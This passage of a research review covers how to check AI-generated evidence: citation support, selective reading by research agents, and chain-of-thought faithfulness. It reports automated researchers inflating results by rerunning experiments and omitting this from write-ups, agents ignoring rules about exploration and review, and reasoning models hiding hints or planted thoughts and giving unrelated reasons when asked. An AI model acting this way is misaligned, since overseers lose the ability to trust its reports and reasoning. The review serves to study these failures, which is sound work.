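Xiao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a claim can match its cited source and still conflict with wider science. But the 27.0% also includes other failures, such as claims that misread their source or have no citation. Huang and colleagues also deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the rate for a whole report could be lower.

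Readers can't easily do this checking themselves. When specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from reports in their own fields, they correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set with known answers. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists improved to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers.

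Huang and colleagues' checker, running on GPT-4.1, reached 83.4% accuracy and cost $1.16 per claim, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. The checker also has to search for literature itself, so it can miss contrary studies for the same reasons as the agent it checks. A report that accurately describes three favourable studies and draws no conclusion beyond them could pass on every claim. Detecting this kind of selection requires looking at the documents as a group.

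### Comparing what an agent read with the whole pool

A pool comparison tests whether the documents an agent read or cited support the same conclusion as all the documents it could have used. Xiao and colleagues fix the candidate pool in advance and give every document a score from −1 to 1. For a medical study, the score is the probability that the treatment increased the outcome minus the probability that it decreased it. For an argument about a public debate, the score is 1 if the document supports the claim and −1 if it opposes the claim. The pool's average score is the target, and an unrepresentative selection will have a different average.

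If someone has scored the whole pool, the comparison requires only subtraction. Xiao and colleagues' method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates the pool's average when only the documents that the agent read have known scores. It starts from this formula:

estimate = average predicted score + (1/K) · Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N · p · s)

N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. The sum covers the documents read. For each one, p is the probability that the search would choose it in the round when it was read, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round.

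The method first predicts every document's score from information available before the search, then adjusts the average using the prediction errors for the documents the agent read. Dividing by p gives more weight to documents that the search was unlikely to open, to make up for the many searches that would have missed them. Dividing by s does the same for documents that the agent reads only if it keeps going.

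As an example, take four studies of speed cameras, one that scores 1 and three that score −1. The pool's average is −0.5. An agent reads one study, and it has a 70% chance of opening the favourable one and a 10% chance of opening each of the others. With one round, K and s are both 1. Suppose the method predicts 0.5 for the favourable study and −0.5 for the others, an average of −0.25. If the agent opens the favourable study, the estimate is

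−0.25 + (1 − 0.5) / (4 × 0.7) ≈ −0.07

and if it opens one of the others, the estimate is

−0.25 + (−1 + 0.5) / (4 × 0.1) = −1.5.

| Method | Agent opens the favourable study (70%) | Agent opens another (30%) | Average over many searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the study read | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Correction, with every prediction set to zero | 0.36 | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| Correction, with the predictions above | −0.07 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
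| Halfway between the prediction and the correction | −0.16 | −0.88 | −0.38 |

On average, the studies the agent reads support the wrong conclusion. The correction makes the estimate right on average, even with useless predictions, but a single search can still give an estimate far from the truth or outside the scale. Good predictions reduce this variation. CESS reduces it further by keeping only part of the correction, as in the last row, and by limiting the result to the range from −1 to 1, but its estimate is no longer exactly right on average.

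### Results on medical questions and with a public agent

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical reviews, with about 16 studies for each question. Two open-weight models each ran four-round searches. The other test used the public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debate topics and counted the first two documents it selected. In the table, error is the average distance from the pool's true average. Order sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when opposing documents rank first instead of supporting ones.

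| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: order sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

With the public agent, changing the order moved the average of the documents read by 0.585 on a scale two units long. In 49% of runs, this average fell into a different category (positive, negative or neutral) from the pool's average. CESS reduced that share to 31%.

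CESS had the lowest error in both tests, but for different reasons. On the medical questions, the full correction was slightly worse than no correction, and CESS helped only after Xiao and colleagues reduced the correction to a little over half strength. With the public agent, most of the improvement came from predictions made without reading any documents, which did almost as well on their own as CESS.

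Simpler methods sometimes did better. In a longer test with up to ten rounds on 36 debate topics, CESS had an error of 0.310, while giving every topic the same average score from earlier topics had an error of 0.279. Taking the average of the documents read and moving it most of the way towards that constant reduced the error to 0.243, although this estimate depended more on the order than CESS did.

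Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simple method of this kind in 28 settings. When the two methods had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to the order in ten settings, with no detectable difference in the other 18. When they were equally sensitive to the order, CESS had lower error in three settings and higher error in ten. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that an agent's reading can misrepresent the pool than that CESS is the best way to correct for it.

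### Why the pool must be known

CESS needs a list of every document in the pool and the probability that the search would open each one. Users of a commercial research agent normally have neither. In the test with the public agent, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's search tool with one that picked documents at random from a fixed collection and recorded the probabilities.

The search must also have some chance of opening every document. If it can't reach part of the pool, Xiao and colleagues report a range. Suppose the reachable documents make up 80% of the pool and average 0.5. The others could all score −1 or all score 1, so the pool's average lies between

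0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

In one simulation, a search that chose documents by a fixed rule could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average. The range estimated for the average always contained the true value, but it covered about 96% of the scale and so provided almost no information. An agent that always opens the top results would cause the same problem.

Even a perfect estimate depends on who assembled the pool of documents. Xiao and colleagues give small and large studies equal weight in their average, and their medical scores record the direction of an effect but not its size. The researchers make no claim about the whole web or the true answer to the question. Auditors could instead weight the documents by quality, provided they fix the weights before the test.

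### Correcting an estimate and finding the cause

The order of the documents doesn't change the pool's average, but it can change what an agent reads. Suppose the documents it reads average 0.6 when supporting ones come first and −0.2 when opposing ones do, a difference of 0.8. A perfect correction would turn both averages into the same estimate of the pool's average, perhaps 0.2. The zero difference between the two estimates would show that the correction works, not that the order had no effect on what the agent read.

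Xiao and colleagues prove that for any method that gives the right pool average under every way of searching, the difference between its estimates before and after a change in search is zero on average, whatever the change did. Finding out what the change did requires running both versions.

They did this with 4,800 searches on medical questions. Either the agent's own search process chose the documents or a program picked them at random. Some searches lasted ten rounds, while in others the agent decided when to stop, which it did after about five. The effect of choosing documents was fairly consistent for the same question, with a repeatability of about 0.68 out of 1, but the effect of the agent's stopping was not, at about 0.10. The difference between two CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of choosing documents, at 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models. These comparisons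 don't show which documents affected the wording of a report, but removal tests can address that.

### Tracing an error to one part of the agent

Many research agents consist of several sub-agents. Typically, searchers summarise pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace a badly cited sentence back through this chain. They first check whether the sub-agent that wrote the sentence departed from the material it received. If not, they check the sub-agent that supplied the material, and continue until they find the error or reach an original document.

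The errors fall into four types: stating something the material doesn't support, relying on material that has no citation, omitting citations, and giving too few. In the open-source system AI-Q, the researcher agent made errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest concerned citations.

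The contrast arises partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the final report. The tracing method is also biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards from the end of the chain and stops at the first error it finds. It therefore misses any earlier mistake the researcher made in the same passage.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. Each fix raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

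The four errors do not include omitting contrary evidence, so notes that accurately describe only the favourable studies would pass this test. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring whether a report discloses conflicting evidence, as well as whether its claims are supported.

### Automated researchers that choose which experiments to report

Some agents run experiments and write papers about the results. Like the sender in Lou's model, who experiments in private, such an agent creates its own candidate pool. It then decides which results to show.

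Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the systems could not have learned it from the internet. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that reflected results on the test set, the data researchers set aside for a final, unbiased measurement. The systems favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their results on the other data were weak.

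Reporting only the best result inflates it even if every number is correct. Suppose a system tries ten equally good versions of a method, and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. A reader who sees only that version will mistake the difference for an improvement.

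Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found no sign that the two systems trained on test data or deliberately reported the measures that made their results look better. When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, they tended to choose the first few on the list or those with strong published results, which were the easier ones, rather than those where their own method did best. But both systems sometimes created their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper.

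Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which the original AI Scientist system picked a flattering measure. The goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but used more computation, and the system's paper presented this as improved efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence.

An automated researcher can also mention contrary evidence and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model deepseek-v4-pro concluded that it had refuted a hypothesis because no method exceeded 85% accuracy on its synthetic data. The model acknowledged that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed this possibility for irrelevant reasons. An earlier version of its experiment, with a stronger signal in the data, had reached 100% accuracy.

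*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports similar behaviour in much stronger models. It describes a test that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

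The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

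The records of these runs contain more evidence about intent than the experiments with human raters did. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and went ahead anyway. This doesn't establish that they left the reruns out of the write-ups to mislead, and Owen and Bye say they can't tell how much of the behaviour was due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The test also covered only one research problem.

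Asking agents to report every experiment may not be enough. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes trials in which agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. Reading the finished paper doesn't reveal much either. When Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had a language model look for the flaws they had studied, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code. If the log records every experiment, an auditor can count the runs and check how many the paper mentions, without having to reconstruct the candidate pool as with a web search.

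## A reasoning model that leaves an influence out of its written reasoning

An auditor can compare an automated researcher's paper with the log of its experiments. When a model writes a chain of thought, it also chooses which considerations to include, and no log records the ones it leaves out. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves, check that it changed the answer, and then look for it in the written reasoning.

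Whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer is a separate question from whether the answer depends on that reasoning. A model could mention a professor's opinion and then answer without using anything it wrote, or it could leave the opinion out and still rely on every step it wrote.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, described by Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter, then gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a new question. The models often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. Their written reasoning supported the chosen answer and never mentioned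 the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. They asked questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

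To see how the rate works, suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. With the hint, 60 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of these cases. The disclosure rate is

15 / 60 = 25%.

Some of these answers might have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose each question has four options, and 20 other answers switch to an option that is neither the original nor the hinted one, ten to each. If chance switches spread evenly over the options, about ten of the 60 switches were also due to chance. If none of those ten mentioned the hint, the rate among answers that the hint really changed is

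15 / (60 − 10) = 30%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues corrected their rates on the same assumption of an even spread.

### Disclosure in newer models

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the hint, but little on the model's size.

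| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

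These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, but Young used more explicit hints, possibly a later version of the model, and a different judge to decide whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young also did not subtract switches that would have happened by chance.

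*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a rerun on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research carried them out. When two models judged the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, Claude 3 Opus gave a faithfulness rate close to the original 39%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one.

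The rerun also contradicts the claim in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) that hint tests were no longer workable because recent Claude models hardly used the hints. In the rerun, every Claude model still sometimes switched to wrong hinted answers, though newer models did so less often than the older ones that Chen, Benton and colleagues had tested.

All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Chance explains part of the gap. A correct hint can only change an answer that was wrong at first, and a model that tries the question again may get it right without help. Such switches go to the correct option, which is also the hinted one, so the assumption that chance switches spread evenly across the options fails here. The researchers therefore asked these questions five times without the hint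 and dropped the 41% that a model answered correctly at least once. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap. Most hint tests rely on wrong hints, so they may overstate how often a model discloses that it took a correct answer from elsewhere.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

In everyday use, an influence may come from an email or web page that the model opens rather than from the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases in 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives evidence of the user's political views. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails,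 from which the model had to infer the user's views.

Among answers that matched the user's views, Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's views did not count. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the same text came from a tool instead of the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the views. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

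The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Answers matched the cued view in only 43 to 58% of the cases that counted, and each scenario had cues for both sides, so some matches may have been coincidences. Like the ten chance switches in the worked example, coincidental matches involve no influence for the model to disclose. Coincidence is unlikely to explain a 77-point difference, because the share of matching answers was similar in every condition.

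### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

Hint tests don't show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the reasoning text. In one test, called early answering, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four probably didn't determine it.

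They also inserted errors into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. A second model then changed 24% to 20%, and the first model continued from there and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it picked 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the altered sentence.

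The table shows results for a model with 175 billion parameters. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted an error.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
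| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On school science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer however its written reasoning was changed. In the logic task, the reasoning often determined the answer even though it hardly improved accuracy. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning in most tasks, probably because they could do more of the work without it. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps.

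A newer experiment supports the link between a task's difficulty and how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases for grade-school mathematics, 22.3% for MMLU and 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Unlike in the other two sets, every error in the grade-school problems was a changed number or operation, but the same kind of error led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task.

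If the answer stays correct, the model may have read the error and corrected it rather than ignored the text. Jia and Mu classified 36% of the MMLU cases as open corrections, but human annotators disagreed with many of these classifications. The model may also give more wrong answers on harder tasks partly because it is worse at spotting errors in them. The figures measure how often a bad step misleads the model, which is narrower than how often the model uses its reasoning.

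### Planted thoughts that the model does not report

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, combined the two questions in one experiment. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of their 50 questions had one item that appeared in almost every list, such as Einstein for the question about scientists. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that told it to leave this item out, and let the model continue as if the thought were its own. One extreme thought was that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and the model hates humans. A more plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

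| Model | Item still listed (extreme) | Thought disclosed (extreme) | Item still listed (plausible) | Thought disclosed (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted thought, the models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so their answers depended heavily on the text. Yet in over 90% of cases they did not disclose the extreme thoughts. They gave unrelated reasons instead, such as a preference for scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

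Hao and colleagues say in one place that the follow-up question went only to models that had dropped the item, and in another that it went to all 30,000 samples. If the rates cover all samples, they include lists that still contained Einstein, where there was nothing to disclose. Leaving those lists out could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible thoughts from 35% to as much as 63%. For extreme thoughts, the overall rate would still be below 10%. The test also required a model to present the thought as its own, so a reply that described it as a strange instruction from elsewhere might not have counted.

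The planted thought was easy to see in the original reasoning, but the models left it out when they were later asked to explain themselves. A model asked for an explanation chooses again what to report, and the result can be less informative than the reasoning it is supposed to explain. Internal signals associated with flattery and deception were strong while the models gave these explanations, but that does not show that the models had the objective that strategic deception requires.

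### What the dependence tests measure

Step removal works like removing passages one at a time from a search assistant's sources. If a is the answer and the reasoning has T steps, the score is

score = (1/T) · Σ | P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i) |

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90, and deleting each of three steps in turn leaves it at 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80. The score is (0 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.17. A high score is meant to indicate faithful reasoning.

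Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that reasoning tended to be unfaithful when removing steps from it had a larger effect on the answer. They compared several measures with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 pieces of reasoning. Step removal scored 0.35 at ranking faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning, where guessing scores 0.5. Among correct answers, the average removal score was 0.23 for faithful reasoning and 0.41 for unfaithful reasoning. A model that has solved a problem may be able to fill in a missing step, whereas one that wrote a justification for an answer it couldn't derive may lose the answer when part of the justification is removed.

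The other calculated measures did somewhat better when the answer was correct, but none detectably beat chance on wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, which read the reasoning and rated it, scored 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements applies to these labels, because the annotators could not see how the models had reached their answers. The labels also favour a language model that reads the text much as the annotators did. But Angdembay and colleagues also found that step removal gave results in the wrong direction on reasoning whose faithfulness labels were based on hints rather than annotators' judgements.

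Another result suggests that disclosure and dependence are simply different properties. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three things of reasoning C that stands between a prompt P and an answer A:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer, so the shared information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
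- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning that omits a hint affecting the answer violates completeness, but it can still be necessary for the answer. On GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet hiding the reasoning from the model affected Qwen3-8B's answers less than the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable. But by their definitions, Qwen3-8B could have disclosed hints more often and still depended less on its reasoning.

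Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *CRoS* that deleting a step or inserting an error also changes the information available to the model. They keep every step but shuffle the order, then measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Using this measure as an extra reward in training raised a small model's rate of disclosing hints to 34.0%, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. Shuffling also has a limitation, which is that it can miss an answer's dependence on the reasoning. If the reasoning lists four independent facts, their order hardly matters, even when the answer depends on all four.

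### Steps that look important and steps that are

Even when an answer depends on the reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model restart 50 times from each step of its own reasoning and measured the share of runs that reached the same final answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in this share when the step is added.

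In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model to make these judgments helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but the trained model still missed most of the important steps when the answer was right.

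A step may have been part of how the model reached its answer yet show no measured effect, because the model would have written an equivalent sentence in nearly every restart anyway. Removal tests have the same problem when two passages state the same fact, since removing one leaves the other in place. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models in thinking mode, were likely to reach the correct answer from the first step on more problems. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each restart still let the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

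### The dispute over omissions

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone can't serve as an explanation of a model's behaviour. They say it must include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation. In their example, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. Lindsey and colleagues analysed the model's internal workings and found that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

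The argument matters because many researchers rely on such text. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought. In 217 of them, the methods or safety claims depended on treating the chain of thought as an account of the model's workings. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything in a large network's computation, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest false. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the written reasoning failed the hint test. Yet replacing the reasoning that failed with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, so the text had contributed to the answer.

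They also traced how the hint reached the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, and c and cₕ the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced. Adding only the hint raises p to 0.30, and adding only the reasoning raises it to 0.45. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the hint works largely through the text, even if the text never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three small models when they used a professor's hint.

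This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't make the text a reliable account of why the model favoured that answer. Even if the invented arithmetic in the trigonometry problem also had a large indirect effect, a reader would still not know that the model had started with the number 4.

Their other main argument is that models often do mention the hint if they get more attempts. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. That sounds high, but a model that mentions the hint 13% of the time will do so at least once in 16 independent attempts with probability

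1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%,

and a user normally sees one attempt. More attempts don't give the model more room in any of them, either. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reasoning without the hint was the longer kind, which also counts against lack of space as the main cause.

Zaman and Srivastava point out that extra attempts hardly increased disclosure of hints in metadata or visual markers, which they argue would be unlikely if disclosure were a matter of luck. But a very low chance of disclosure per attempt would produce the same pattern, since a 0.1% chance rises to only 1.6% over 16 attempts. The language model that judged disclosure was also weak. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the texts that mentioned it. Counting the best of 16 attempts gives this judge 16 chances to mark a text wrongly as mentioning the hint. The researchers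 repeated two of their dependence tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and those results held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend checking written reasoning with other tests, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, though they consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "unfaithful" means. Hint tests count only answers that the hint changed, so the hint was critical in each case. Omitting it is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' definition, but by Zaman and Srivastava's, the steps shown may be faithful and the account merely incomplete. For a reader, the omission is selective citation, because the text leaves out the hint that decided between two answers, even though every step shown may have contributed.

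The choice of word affects what developers should do. Developers who treat a mention of the hint as the goal may train models to mention planted hints, but learn little about influences that nobody planted. Zaman and Srivastava warn against this and suggest rewarding models for revealing the real factors behind their decisions.

### What users see of the reasoning

Most of these studies examined the full reasoning, which many users never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where the 12 open-weight models had followed a hint. Words connected with the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such a word, though its reasoning did in 93% of cases.

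These figures probably overstate how much the models held back. The prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so a short reply without reasons was enough. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in long reasoning unrelated to a hint. Even so, a reader who saw only the answers would have missed most of the disclosures.

Commercial products often show users a summary instead of the model's full written reasoning. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models in the rerun provide only a summary. Users therefore see only part of what the model chose to write.

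In the worked example, the reasoning disclosed the hint in 15 of 60 cases. Suppose it had disclosed the hint in 30 cases, but the summaries had dropped half of those mentions. A tester who saw only the summaries would still report 25%. In the rerun, the newest GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following wrong hints and rarely disclosed them. Without the full text of the reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the hints were missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summaries.

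## What each test catches and misses

A hint test requires access to the model's full reasoning, which many products hide. Other tests require other kinds of access, and an answer can pass one test but fail another.

| Test | Evidence it suits | Failure it detects | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | Cited sources | The source doesn't back the claim | Answers from memory; contrary sources left out | The answer and the cited text |
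| Removal test | Passages, prototypes, training examples, reasoning steps | The evidence made no difference to the output | Use of evidence that has a duplicate; contrary evidence left out | A way to delete the evidence and rerun or retrain the model |
| Planting test | Cited passages | The model picks citations by matching words | A well-chosen source attached to an answer from memory | A way to edit the passages and rerun the model |
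| Hint test | Written reasoning | The reasoning omits a known influence | Influences nobody planted; whether the answer depended on the reasoning | The full reasoning and control of the input |
| Pool comparison | Cited sources, documents read, reported experiments | The selection favours one side | Whether the evidence influenced the output; anything outside the pool | Scores for the whole pool, or for the documents read plus the chance of reading each |
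| Inspection of internals | Anything the model itself computes | The calculation differs from what the display implies | Selection outside the model, such as search ranking | The model's parameters or internal numbers |

Removal, planting and hint tests all change what the model reads and assume that it otherwise behaves normally, which isn't always true. When Abbas and colleagues replaced numbers in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number in about a quarter of cases but also stated the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. The four smaller models in the same family did this once in total. The set-up also affects the results. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the share of claims drawn from memory from 5.4% to 12.6%.

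Inspecting a model's internals can catch what the other tests miss, but the results may hold for only one model. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to recognise reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. On wrong answers, where no calculated measure beat chance, a probe scored about 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B (guessing scores 0.5), but there was no reliable signal in Qwen-2.5-7B. On correct answers, there was a signal in Qwen but no reliable one in Llama. Probes trained on correct answers did not work on wrong ones, and vice versa.

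The probes' results also depended on the source of their training examples. Probes trained on reasoning from a model told to justify a given answer could easily recognise that kind of reasoning, but they failed on the human-labelled cases. Probes trained on answers that a hint had changed did better, though only for some combinations of model and subject.

A test that beats chance may still be too inaccurate to use for warning readers. Abbas and colleagues show that warnings do more good than harm only if

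share of warnings that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

where c is the cost of missing a bad citation divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the costs are equal, more than half the warnings must be correct, and no detector they tested managed that. If a miss is three times as costly, a quarter is enough. At that ratio, their detector reduced total costs on three of six models, by 32% on one and by less than 8% on the other two.

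### One drug, ten trials

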